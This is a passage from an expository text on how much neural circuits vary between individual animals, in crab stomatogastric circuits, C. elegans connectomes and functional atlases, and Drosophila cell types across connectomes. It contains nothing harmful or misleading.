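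The journal printed replies alongside the article. Peter Getting, who studied the *Tritonia* swim, called his "Central pattern generators can be understood". Other replies proposed a practical approach or discussed sensory input, and some, including *Neuroethological analysis of central pattern generators* (1980), discussed the study of natural behaviour. Selverston titled his answer to the replies "Toward understanding central pattern generators".

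The stomatogastric ganglion was the best place to find out whether missing cells were the main problem, because very few were missing. By 1995 Selverston was arguing that a complete description of a circuit, which biologists had generally assumed would explain its output, was "only the first step". Substances called neuromodulators, which reach the ganglion through nerve fibres or the blood, change its cells and synapses for minutes or hours, so the same neurons with the same connections can produce a different movement. A wiring diagram leaves out the quantities that neuromodulators change, such as the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. If those quantities were the same in every animal under the same conditions, researchers could measure them once and add them to the diagram.

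### The same neuron in different crabs

They are not the same. A neuron's electrical behaviour depends on its ion channels, which are pores in the membrane that let particular charged atoms through. The conductance for one kind of channel measures how easily current flows through all the cell's channels of that kind, so a cell with more of them has a higher conductance.

In a 2006 paper, Schulz, Goaillard and Marder measured three potassium currents in the LP neurons of Jonah crabs, along with the messenger RNA (the working copies of a gene from which a cell makes protein) for the corresponding channels. The currents and RNA levels both varied two- to fourfold between animals. This variation was probably not just measurement error, because for two of the channels the neurons with more RNA also had more current. It also could not come from recording different members of a group, since each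 crab has only one LP. The two PD neurons of a single crab had similar RNA levels for two channel types, although these levels differed from crab to crab.

Goaillard and colleagues extended this to the circuit in 2009. They measured the strengths of two synapses, a current that a neuromodulator switches on, and the expression of six channel genes, taking several of these measurements in each ganglion. All varied considerably, and many correlated with one another and with details of the rhythm, such as when a neuron fired within the cycle. Some of the variation therefore does have effects in normal conditions, and the pyloric rhythm is similar but not identical across crabs.

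The timing of LP's firing depends on several quantities that vary between animals. In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022) note that currents in one neuron type can differ substantially between individuals while the neurons keep their places in the cycle. They conclude that the time course of LP's synaptic input limits how far its firing can shift.

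The shapes of the cells vary too. In *When complex neuronal structures may not matter*, Otopalik, Sutton and colleagues (2017) filled one gastric mill (GM) neuron with dye in each of 14 crabs and traced its branches. Total branch length and number of branch points both had a coefficient of variation of 0.4. GM neurons drive the teeth, not the pylorus. A crab usually has four of them, so part of this variation may reflect which of the four the researchers filled. That problem doesn't arise for LP, since a crab has only one. In their study of four cell types, Otopalik and colleagues traced four LP neurons, and the total branch length of each ranged from 14 to 41 millimetres.

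To test whether such different trees handle signals differently, the team used flashes of ultraviolet light to release glutamate at 7 to 20 places on each of ten GM neurons, and recorded the responses in the cell body. They measured the reversal potential, the voltage at which a response changes direction. If a signal faded on its way to the cell body, responses from distant branches would appear to reverse at a different voltage. The apparent reversal potential hardly varied within a neuron, with a coefficient of variation of 0.04. Slow signals evidently spread through the whole cell with little loss, so their exact route matters little. Neurons in this ganglion communicate mainly by slow changes in voltage, which suits a cell with irregular branches. Fast signals such as spikes fade more, and the experiment doesn't show that branching is irrelevant to them.

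### Twenty million model circuits

Researchers can easily set every conductance in a model to a chosen value, which nobody can do in a living ganglion. Prinz and colleagues simulated every combination of a fixed set of cells and synaptic strengths to see how many produced a normal rhythm.

They reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for AB and the two PDs together, one for LP, and one for all the PYs. They left out two other types of pyloric neuron. Each model cell had eight currents, and versions of a cell differed only in their conductances. The cells came from an existing collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons. They chose five LPs, six PYs, and five pacemakers whose bursts resembled those of the real one. To qualify as an LP or PY, a cell had to rebound after both weak and strong inhibition. It counted as an LP if it rebounded within 250 milliseconds of the end of weak inhibition,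 and as a PY if it took 300 to 500 milliseconds.

Seven synapses connected the cells. The pacemaker had a fast and a slow synapse onto LP and the same onto PY, LP and PY inhibited each other, and LP inhibited the pacemaker. Each of the four synapses onto LP or the pacemaker could take five strengths, namely 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance). At 0 the synapse is absent, and at 100 it practically dictates the voltage of the receiving cell. The three synapses onto PY had a sixth option, 1 nanosiemens. The number of circuits was therefore

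$$5^4 \times 6^3 \times (5 \times 5 \times 6) = 20{,}250{,}000$$

where the first two factors count the settings of the synapses and the bracket counts the 150 combinations of cells. The simulations took several months on a cluster of processors.

Many circuits failed because a cell stayed silent, fired continuously or skipped every second cycle, or because the bursts were irregular. Prinz and colleagues called a circuit "pyloric-like" if all three cells burst regularly, the pacemaker stopped before LP started, and LP both started and stopped before PY. For the stricter label "pyloric", they measured 15 features of the rhythm, including its period, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. All 15 had to lie within two standard deviations of the average for the 99 lobsters. The period, for example, had to be between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

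| Circuits | Number | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Pyloric-like | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Pyloric | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 pyloric circuits varied widely. All 150 combinations of cells appeared, and six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength tested, from absent to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits. The corresponding synapse in real animals is also weak. In one pair of circuits with almost the same bursts, every conductance the paper compares differed at least threefold.

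Two standard deviations is a wide range, so the outputs might have seemed similar partly because the test was loose. The team therefore picked three pyloric circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively. Within each group, most synapses still covered their full range of strengths. The pacemaker cell varied less freely because its own burst period largely set the pace of the circuit, so the fast, medium and slow groups used different pacemakers.

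Biologists use the word degeneracy for this situation, in which different sets of components or parameter values produce the same function.

### How much freedom the models show

Conductances still matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. A synapse's strength can span the full tested range across the working circuits and still have little room to vary within any one of them, where the other values are already fixed. Prinz and colleagues similarly conclude that the output depends on correlated values of many conductances. The 2.2% pass rate means little for living animals, because it depends on which strengths and cells the team included.

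The choice of cells also favoured success. Every LP and PY in the pool was already known to rebound with a suitable delay, and every pacemaker already burst at a suitable rate. The finding that all 150 combinations can work therefore applies to cells with similar behaviour and different conductances. It doesn't show that arbitrary cells would work, but it is still informative because the six PYs, for instance, range fivefold in sodium conductance.

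In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs, Selverston and colleagues questioned whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out how real circuits are built, and concluded from their own experiments and modelling that the question was still open. This is a fair criticism of the 2004 study taken alone. A search through models can show that very different circuits would work, but not that development or natural selection makes use of them. Some of the working models lack synapses that the real ganglion has. Prinz and colleagues themselves noted that a real circuit must also work under many neuromodulators, which could rule out some of the solutions.

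Other work has strengthened the general conclusion. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used a simpler type of model neuron and selected circuits that fired in the same order with similar timing. Seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. Because the result appears in two quite different kinds of model, it is less likely to be a quirk of either one.

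Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, returned to the question in living cells. They used dynamic clamp, the technique used to add and subtract a synapse in *Tritonia*, to connect a real neuron from the ganglion to a simulated one so that each inhibited the other. The real neurons were of four named types, including LP and PD. Within a type, basic electrical properties varied twofold to sevenfold. The team tested each neuron in 49 circuits, combining seven synaptic strengths with seven strengths of an added membrane current. Despite their differences, all the neurons could form circuits with similar output at some of these settings. Adjusting synapses and membrane currents can therefore compensate for real variation between neurons, at least in a circuit of two cells, although here the experimenters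 found the settings rather than the crab's own nervous system.

### Why an average animal may not work

If working circuits differ this much, describing a circuit by its average is risky. Suppose a rhythm depends on only two conductances, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and appears only when their product is near 12. One animal has the values 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. Both have a product of 12 and a normal rhythm. The averages are 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so a model with the average values has no rhythm.

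This is not an accident of the numbers. If one animal has $g_1 = a$ and the other $g_1 = b$, and both have a product of exactly 12, the product of their averages is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} \cdot \frac{12/a + 12/b}{2} = 12 \cdot \frac{(a+b)^2}{4ab}$$

which is always greater than 12 unless $a$ and $b$ are equal. The working combinations lie on a curve, and the midpoint of any two of them lies off it. The error grows as the animals become more different. At 1 and 12 for one animal and 12 and 1 for the other, the product of the averages is about 42.

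Combining measurements from different animals can mislead more than averaging them. A researcher who measured $g_1$ in the first animal and $g_2$ in the second would get 2 and 2, with a product of 4. Measuring $g_1$ in the second animal and $g_2$ in the first would give 6 and 6, with a product of 36. A model built from such measurements has the same weakness as the fourth step of the A, B and C experiment, which combined numbers from different animals in one circuit.

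The problem also arises in more realistic models. In *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (2002), Golowasch, Goldman, Abbott and Marder varied five conductances of a model neuron at random and kept the versions that fired exactly one spike at the peak of each slow wave of voltage. When they gave a model neuron the average conductances of that group, it fired three spikes per wave. The group occupied a curved region that did not contain its own average, as in the toy example.

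Measuring more animals doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of average values that don't produce the rhythm together. In the toy example, averaging the logarithms instead gives about 3.46 for each conductance and a product of 12, but one would have to know in advance that the rhythm depends on a product. Taking several measurements in each animal, as Goaillard and colleagues did, at least preserves the combinations of values that work.

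Averaging the small networks P and Q failed because their units were in a different order, and matching the units would have solved the problem. Here the parts are correctly matched from the start, and averaging still fails. Identifying every cell lets a researcher compare corresponding cells, but the average of their measurements may not describe a working circuit. The same caution applies to averaging trained networks that reach the same performance with different weights.

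### Heat and acid

If animals reach the same rhythm with different conductances, they should respond differently once conditions become extreme enough. Temperature is a good test because it changes every channel and synapse at once, though not all by the same amount. Crabs also experience temperature changes as the sea warms and cools.

Tang and colleagues reported in 2010 that warming the crab ganglion from 7 to 23 °C made the pyloric rhythm about four times faster, but each neuron kept its place in the cycle. In 2012 they reported that above 23 °C the rhythm became disorganised and eventually stopped, which they called a crash, and that it returned when the ganglion was cooled. Ganglia that had looked alike at normal temperatures broke down at different temperatures and in different ways. Some of this variation came from the crabs' recent surroundings, since crabs that had spent weeks in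 cold water had less regular rhythms at high temperatures than crabs from warm water.

The results for acidity were similar. In 2018 Haley, Hampton and Marder exposed the ganglion to a range from pH 5.5 to 10.4. The pyloric rhythm generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8, although ion channels are sensitive to changes within that range. At the extremes it was more vulnerable to acid than to alkali, and responses differed considerably between animals. In 2024 Hampton, Kedia and Marder varied pH and temperature together. The rhythms at different pH levels differed only slightly until the ganglia were close to crashing, but the ganglia crashed at a lower temperature in both acid and alkaline saline.

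These experiments fit the idea of hidden differences in conductance, but they don't prove it, because nobody measured all the conductances of a crab's circuit and then predicted when it would crash. Models make the link more plausible. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* took the 2004 model, made its currents sensitive to temperature, and produced several versions that kept their rhythm across a range of temperatures. Within a single version, the relative contributions of the currents could change as the temperature rose, so the effect of removing one current could depend on the temperature.

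A more recent study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, perturbed 100 models that had similar rhythms but very different parameters. The models differed in which changes they could tolerate, much as the crabs did. But in every model, the rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the cells' own conductances than to changes in the synapses. If that is also true of animals, a map of connections leaves out the quantities that matter most to the rhythm.

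### What repeats from crab to crab

The neurons, their main connections and the order in which they fire are the same from animal to animal, apart from small differences in the number of PYs. Biologists have relied on this consistency even across species. The wiring diagram that Selverston printed in 1995 combines data from several crustaceans. Combining data this way works for a list of connections, provided the species share them, but it is unsafe for conductances, even within one species.

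Finding the same cells again in other animals was less essential for the basic wiring diagram here than in *Aplysia*, because a ganglion with 30 neurons that keeps its rhythm for hours allows many recordings in one animal, including recordings of the rhythm itself. Finding the same cells again was indispensable for the work on variation, as it was in *Tritonia*.

The explanation of the firing order holds for other lobsters and crabs because it needs only a few relations between quantities, such as PY recovering from inhibition more slowly than LP, and many sets of conductances satisfy those relations. Explaining why one crab's rhythm fails at a particular temperature would require that crab's own values. In *Invertebrate central pattern generator circuits* (2010), Selverston judged that a reasonable number of circuits had been described in enough detail to explain mechanistically. He was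 more hopeful than he had been in 1980, and his judgment is justified for how these circuits produce their normal rhythms.

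## The wiring of C. elegans compared across animals

When Selverston complained in 1980 that nobody could find all the interneurons in a typical circuit, a group in Cambridge was already mapping every neuron in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm is about a millimetre long and lives in damp soil and rotting plants. Its hermaphrodite, the sex that makes both eggs and sperm, has 302 neurons. All of them are identified neurons, so if repeated wiring is enough to explain any nervous system, it should be enough to explain this one.

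### A name for every neuron

The worm's cells divide in such a reproducible order that by 1983 biologists had traced every cell's ancestry from the fertilised egg to the adult. Each neuron also has its own combination of position, shape and connections. Each class of neurons has a three-character name, and extra letters give a neuron's position, so AVAL and AVAR are the left and right AVA neurons. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* sorts the 302 neurons into 118 classes of 1 to 13 members each. The mammalian cerebellum, by comparison, has more than ten billion neurons in only five classes.

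This regularity was one reason Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, chose the worm in the 1960s. In *Wormy Logic*, the historian and philosopher of science Rachel Ankeny (2006) writes that he wanted an animal with simple and invariant development, even though these traits are unusual among its close relatives. How much repeats from worm to worm is therefore weak evidence about other animals. Hermaphrodites also fertilise themselves, so a laboratory can breed worms that are genetically identical for practical purposes.

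### One diagram from several worms

John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner published the wiring diagram in 1986. They cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Then they followed each nerve fibre through about 8,000 prints, mostly by hand, writing labels on the prints with drafting pens. They recorded every synapse twice, once for each of the two cells, and rechecked any that appeared only once. The diagram has about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 junctions with muscle, and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly from cell to cell.

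White and colleagues pieced the diagram together from several worms. The nerve ring, the dense bundle of fibres in the head where most of the synapses are, came from an old hermaphrodite called N2U, as did the front half of the body. Another series of slices covered the tail. The group had not reconstructed the stretch between them in any hermaphrodite, so they filled it in from a male. They used a larva called JSH only to check the nerve ring. To join the pieces, they matched cells and fibres where two series overlapped, which worked because the structure was nearly the same in each. The diagram therefore rests on the same assumption as the chain from A to B to C, applied to a whole nervous system.

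Their search for errors also relied on regularity. Much of the nervous system is symmetrical, so they rechecked the photographs wherever the left and right sides differed. This check would preserve real asymmetries but miss any mistake that happened to make the two sides match. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) also points to a major gap in the diagram, in the ventral nerve cord, which earlier attempts at a complete diagram had filled by assuming, without justification, that some neurons were representative of others.

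Ankeny calls the result a descriptive model. She introduced the idea in 2000, in *Fashioning Descriptive Models in Biology*, and *Wormy Logic* develops it. A descriptive model comes before explanation. It describes a typical worm, which need not exist, and researchers can then compare mutants with it and ask which genetic differences go with which differences in wiring. On Ankeny's account, the group combined several animals partly for practical reasons and partly because they thought it necessary to remove individual differences in favour of a "canonical" nervous system.

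She is right that no single worm had all the wiring shown in the diagram. But the diagram combines pieces from different animals rather than averaging them, so each piece keeps the peculiarities of the animal it came from. The nerve ring section comes largely from N2U, which later researchers have treated as one more individual to compare with others.

### The touch circuit

Stroking a worm's head with a fine hair makes it back away, and stroking it near the tail makes it move forward. Martin Chalfie and colleagues explained both responses in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985), using the reconstructions before the full diagram was published.

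They began with six touch receptors, whose long fibres run just under the skin: the ALM pair and AVM towards the front, and the PLM pair and PVM towards the back. The wiring showed which cells the receptors connect to, narrowing the search to five pairs of interneurons and the motor neurons beyond them. Chalfie told Scientific American, for *The Connectome Debate*, that without the diagram "we simply would not have known which cells were connected to which".

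A wiring diagram doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, or which of a cell's many partners matter for a given movement. So the team used a laser to destroy the precursors of chosen cells in young worms, then tested the worms' responses.

| Cells killed | What the worm could no longer do |
|---|---|
| ALM pair and AVM | Back away from a touch to the head |
| PLM pair | Move forward from a touch to the tail |
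| AVD pair | Back away from a touch to the head (young larvae) |
| PVC pair | Move forward from a touch to the tail |
| AVA pair | Coordinate backward movement |
| AVB pair | Coordinate forward movement |

The first four rows list the routes that touch signals take to the motor system, and the last two list interneurons without which the worm cannot move in one direction. Older worms have a second route from the head receptors, through AVB, that younger worms lack.

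Researchers had to be able to find the same cells in different worms, because a worm has to die before it can be sliced, so the worms used to map the wiring could not also be used to study behaviour. Knowing the cell lineage was just as important as knowing the cells' names, because killing AVD by way of its precursor requires knowing which dividing cell will produce it. *C. elegans* was too small for the electrical recordings researchers needed, but White and colleagues could match its motor neurons to those of the much larger *Ascaris*, in which recordings had shown which classes excite and which inhibit.

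Tapping a worm's dish makes the worm withdraw, and this response changes with repetition, as the gill reflex of *Aplysia* does. Wicks and Rankin (1995), in *Integration of mechanosensory stimuli in Caenorhabditis elegans*, started from the touch circuit to find the neurons responsible for the worm's response.

All of this assumes that the worms used in the laser experiments had the same connections as those examined under the microscope, at least where the connections mattered.

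### Eight worms of different ages

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, reconstructed the brains of eight hermaphrodites, of which six were larvae and two were young adults. They defined the brain as the nerve ring and the neighbouring ventral ganglion. The worms were genetically identical and grew up on the same food at the same temperature. Genetic differences therefore cannot explain any variation in their wiring, though they remained a possible explanation for *Tritonia*.

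The team could identify every neuron in every worm, even though a few cell bodies sat in the wrong ganglion and a few fibres went round the nerve ring the wrong way. Contacts between fibres were also consistent across worms. Fibres grew about fivefold in length between hatching and adulthood, but nearly all of those that touched at hatching still touched in the adult. Over the same period, the number of synapses rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000.

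Witvliet and colleagues counted two cells as connected if at least one chemical synapse led from one to the other. They found 3,113 such connections across the eight worms and sorted them as follows.

1. Connections that were weak and did not appear symmetrically on the left and right counted as variable. There were 1,647 of these.

2. The team pooled the rest into left-right pairs and tested whether each pair gained or lost synapses with age, relative to the others. A connection counted as "developmentally dynamic" if the trend was statistically significant and the number of synapses changed at least fivefold.

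3. Of those left over, connections present in at least seven of the eight worms counted as stable, and the others as variable.

| Class | Share of connections in the adult | Share of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | about 43% | about 72% |
| Changing with age | about 14% | about 12% |
| Variable | about 43% | about 16% |

How similar two worms look therefore depends on whether one counts connections or synapses. About 57% of an adult's connections belong to the shared part of the wiring, but those connections contain about 84% of the synapses. In adults, stable connections had an average of 6.6 synapses, compared with 1.4 for variable ones. The 2011 paper's figure for connections that are reproducible between animals, more than 75%, lies between 57% and 84%.

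Individual variable connections are also rarer than one might think from the table. Each worm had on average 323 of the 1,647 connections from the first step, so on average each connection appeared in fewer than two of the eight worms. Reconstructing a ninth worm would probably add many more variable connections.

Wiring looks more regular when researchers compare groups of cells rather than individual cells. Randel, Shahidi and colleagues (2015) found very similar eye circuits in two larvae of a marine worm (*Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome*). However, they could match only some of the cells one to one and compared the others by type.

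In *C. elegans*, connections from motor neurons to muscle varied least, and the outputs of modulatory neurons, which release substances that spread beyond the synapse, varied most. Connections among interneurons, and from interneurons to motor neurons, tended to keep their relative strength with age. This may help explain why the description of the touch circuit held up even though it was pieced together from different worms, since the central part of the circuit consists of such connections. This link is only suggestive, because most of the circuit's motor neurons lie outside the region the team reconstructed.

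### How much could be error

Weak connections are the easiest to miss or imagine when reading electron micrographs. Witvliet and colleagues had three people mark the chemical synapses independently and kept only those that at least two had marked. Fibre fragments that could not be traced to any cell held only 0.13% of the synapses. Marking errors should also produce more false connections where there are more synapses to mark, but the proportion of variable connections did not rise with the number of synapses.

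The team also looked for a cutoff that would remove the variable connections and keep the stable ones, but found none. Synapses in variable connections were only slightly smaller than the others, and 78% of them were at sites where the sending cell faced several partners at once, at least one of which had a stable connection. The team takes this as evidence that the variable connections aren't annotation errors. It is good evidence that the release sites are real, but weaker evidence about the partners. The team considered any cell within 100 nanometres of a release site a possible partner, and the partners in variable connections took up less of the receiving area on average. Some of these cells may be neighbours that receive very little of the signal.

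Another group later re-read the photographs of N2U and added 1,109 connections to the original list. Only 16% of the additions were also present in both of the new adults. The same worm can therefore look much more individual after a second reading, so comparing diagrams from different laboratories is risky. This risk applies to one of the paper's own checks, which compared its two adults with the 1986 version of N2U and found that about half of the connections were variable.

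Errors and annotation standards could account for some of the 43%, and requiring more evidence for each connection would reduce that share. They are unlikely to account for all of it, given the agreement rule and the differences between cell types. The effects of age are harder to separate from differences between individuals, because most ages had only one worm. The analysis also left out gap junctions, which the team could not mark reliably.

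### Identifying neurons by colour

Electron microscopy shows connections in dead worms. To find out what those connections do, researchers need to recognise neurons in living worms, and position alone is not a reliable guide. *Deep neural networks to register and annotate cells* notes that neurons in the head keep fairly similar positions, but that nobody has shown position to be enough to identify neurons with full accuracy.

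NeuroPAL, a genetically engineered strain of worm, solves much of this problem. Its neurons make four fluorescent proteins in combinations that depend on which genes are active in each cell. *Toward a more accurate 3D atlas of C. elegans neurons* explains that the colour map is the same in every worm, so a researcher can identify a neuron by comparing its colour and position with a reference atlas. An older technique called Brainbow colours neurons at random, so its colours can't be used to match neurons between animals.

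Naming the neurons lets researchers pool recordings from many animals. *Unifying community-wide whole-brain imaging datasets enables robust automated neuron identification* describes naming them by hand as the bottleneck, since it takes much labour and expertise. Several groups have trained software to do it, and one program labels more than 100 classes of neuron in the head.

Colour also helps avoid the circularity that arises when biologists identify a neuron by its connections. NeuroPAL's colours come from gene activity, so biologists can name a neuron without looking at its connections or responses. If that neuron then responds in the same way in many worms, the naming method has not produced the agreement. Mistakes occur, especially in the crowded ventral ganglion, and a misnamed neuron would look like a difference between animals.

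### Stimulating neurons one by one

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used NeuroPAL to measure how signals travel through the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. They used a narrowly focused laser to activate a single neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. They did this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each.

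Forty minutes allows at most 80 stimulations, and the head has 188 neurons, so no single worm could have provided the whole atlas. Pooling data across worms gave measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Each of these pairs was measured between 1 and 59 times. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) had a functional connection, meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, possibly through other cells. The test could also show that a pair had no functional connection, but for many pairs the data were inconclusive.

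Some results agreed with the wiring. For instance, activating the right AVE neuron excited AVA, and the two are connected by gap junctions and many synapses. Pairs of neurons with a direct anatomical connection were more likely to have a functional one, and the likelihood fell as the path between two neurons grew longer. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs passed the test for having no functional connection.

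For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, so that signals could take every available path. Synapse counts set the strengths of the connections, and gene activity indicated which ones inhibit. They scored the agreement between predicted and measured responses with $R^2$, usually defined as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(y_i - \hat{y}_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(y_i - \bar{y}\right)^2}$$

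where $y_i$ is the measured response of pair $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted response and $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. It did get something right, since the pairs with the largest predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

Poor guesses about the strengths and signs were an obvious possible cause of the mismatch. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY by releasing a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule. So the team optimized the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, using only connections in the diagram. The fit improved but stayed poor.

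### Signals outside the synapses

Some of the missing connections do not use synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides and other substances that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. White and colleagues had warned in 1986 that electron micrographs would not show such signalling. To test its effect, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts most of this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well.

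The neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three classes of sensory neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. But all three responded strongly in normal worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest routes through the wiring from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four reconstructed worms. A researcher with only that worm's wiring diagram might have explained the responses by a path that most worms lack.

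A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in normal worms but not in the mutants. One pair was the left and right AVD cells of the touch circuit. Activating the right cell excites the left, although three of the four reconstructions show no direct connection between them and the fourth shows only a very weak gap junction. These signals were about as fast as the others, so they can't be dismissed as slow background changes in the worm's overall state. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since provided a draft map of such signalling, based on which neurons make which neuropeptides and receptors. The mapped network is dense and spans the whole nervous system.

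Part of the disagreement between wiring and activity may have other causes. The simulation needed assumptions about timing and how neurons respond to input. The synapse counts came from different worms, so individual differences in wiring could contribute. The engineered worms were also less healthy than normal ones. Before being immobilised for the experiment, they crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. None of these factors explains why a single mutation removes the responses to RID.

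Like the 1986 diagram, the atlas does not describe any single worm. It reports average responses, and the responses of most pairs of neurons varied between trials and between animals, sometimes in sign. In recordings of spontaneous activity from other immobilised worms, the atlas was still a better predictor of which neurons would be active together than either the synapse counts or the simulation based on them.

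Researchers now combine the two kinds of map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core set of neurons that control crawling forwards and backwards, far fewer than in the whole head. It stimulates each model neuron in turn and compares the simulated responses with those in the atlas, which contain information about excitation and inhibition that the wiring lacks. Without stimulation, the model settles into a state in which the neurons for forward movement are more active than those for reversing.

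## The fruit fly brain and its mushroom body

Every neuron in *C. elegans* has its own name, so researchers rarely have to argue about which cells are of the same kind. In the brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, most neurons belong to cell types with several or many members, and researchers have to decide where one type ends and the next begins. A structure in the fly brain called the mushroom body stores memories of smells, even though much of its wiring differs from fly to fly.

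### Three hemispheres from two flies

*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin et al., 2024) compares two connectomes. FlyWire covers the whole brain of a female fly, and the hemibrain covers most of one side of the central brain of another female. Together they include three hemispheres. The two in FlyWire share genes, upbringing and the microscope that imaged them, so any difference between them must have another cause. The team wanted to know whether the FlyWire connectome was a "snowflake", accurate for one fly and no other.

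About 32,000 neurons lie wholly within the central brain, and their numbers on the left and right sides differ by only 27. The team found oddities such as an extra branch or a misrouted bundle of fibres in 0.4% of central brain neurons. The fibres in one such bundle looped round the wrong side of the mushroom body's stalk but still reached their usual targets.

### Cell types as predictions

The hemibrain's neurons had been sorted by shape into 5,235 types, about 90% of which were new and so based on one hemisphere of one animal. Schlegel and colleagues treated each type as a prediction that a distinct group of cells with the same properties would appear in both FlyWire hemispheres. They mapped the hemibrain neurons into FlyWire's coordinates, scored how similar their shapes were to those of FlyWire neurons, and checked the best candidates by eye. For difficult cases they also compared connections.

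From a sample, the team estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a very similar counterpart in FlyWire. Matching cell types was much harder. The team matched 56% of the hemibrain types unambiguously and another 13% after merging or splitting them, but could not find the remaining 32%. Some failures occurred because the hemibrain cuts neurons off at its edges. More often, several similar types lay side by side, and a FlyWire neuron fitted two or three of them about equally well.

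The hemibrain team had split cell types when in doubt, reasoning that others could merge them later. But with only one brain to examine, even an expert can hardly tell a difference between two types from a chance difference between two cells. Some of the boundaries were therefore in the wrong place, and merging types could not correct them.

The team therefore proposed that neurons make up one cell type if each of them resembles a set of cells in another brain more closely than it resembles the remaining cells in its own. Suppose that three neurons in one brain have branches 10, 12 and 20 units long, and three in another brain have branches 11, 11.2 and 20.5 units long. The two neurons with the longest branches form one type. The other four form a second type, because the gap between 10 and 12 in the first brain has no counterpart in the second. In practice, a computer arranges all the neurons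 in a tree by similarity, and the team looks for the smallest branches of the tree that contain cells from all three hemispheres in roughly equal numbers.

This procedure can split types as well as merge them. The hemibrain type AOTU063 has six neurons in each hemisphere, all of the same shape. Their connections divide them into two groups, each with equal numbers of cells from every hemisphere, so the type should be split in two. In part of the fly's navigation centre, the procedure reduced 146 hemibrain types to 114.

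The definition also sets a limit that Bullock's "equivalent cells" lacked, because a difference counts only if it recurs. Cell types therefore recur by definition, and their recurrence is no longer a discovery. Researchers can still discover how many neurons fall into such groups and whether a type found in some brains also appears in the next one. The team tested this with new types that they had defined from the two FlyWire hemispheres alone. When they added the hemibrain, they could keep only 70% of these types, with minor edits, so the two sides of one fly are evidently not enough to define a cell type reliably.

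Of the cell types the team could match, 59% have a single cell in each hemisphere, which makes these cells identified neurons in the usual sense. Only 3% of the neurons that are alone in their type on both sides of FlyWire have more than one counterpart in the hemibrain. Types with more cells vary more in number.

### Which connections recur

To compare wiring, Schlegel and colleagues pooled the cells of each type and counted all the synapses from one type to another as one connection. This comparison is less strict than the one between worms, which matched single cells. They found 572,980 such connections across the three hemispheres.

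| Connection | How often it recurs |
|---|---|
| Any hemibrain connection, looked for in FlyWire | 53% |
| Any connection on FlyWire's left, looked for on its right | 61% |
| Any connection on FlyWire's right, looked for on its left | 59% |
| Hemibrain connection with one synapse, looked for in one FlyWire hemisphere | 42% |
| Hemibrain connection with one synapse, looked for in both | 16% |
| Connection with more than ten synapses, looked for in the other hemispheres | over 90% |

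Connections with more than ten synapses make up 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses. So although nearly half of the hemibrain's connections are missing from the other fly, most of its synapses are in connections that both flies have. Variable connections in worms are also numerous but weak.

The two sides of one fly's brain differ almost as much as the brains of two flies do. *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome* (Schlegel, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already found this for selected neurons in the smell system, where cells of one type varied about as much within a brain as across two brains. Both sides of a brain develop with the same genes and the same food, so genetic differences aren't needed to explain most of this variation.

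Synapse numbers repeat less well than the connections themselves. A hemibrain connection with 30 synapses has 29 in FlyWire on average, but a quarter of these connections have fewer than 13 in FlyWire, and one in twenty has one or two. The rule about strong connections also has exceptions. A neuron called DNp42 receives 34 synapses from the type PLP146 on FlyWire's right side and none on its left or in the hemibrain.

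### Noise from the measurement

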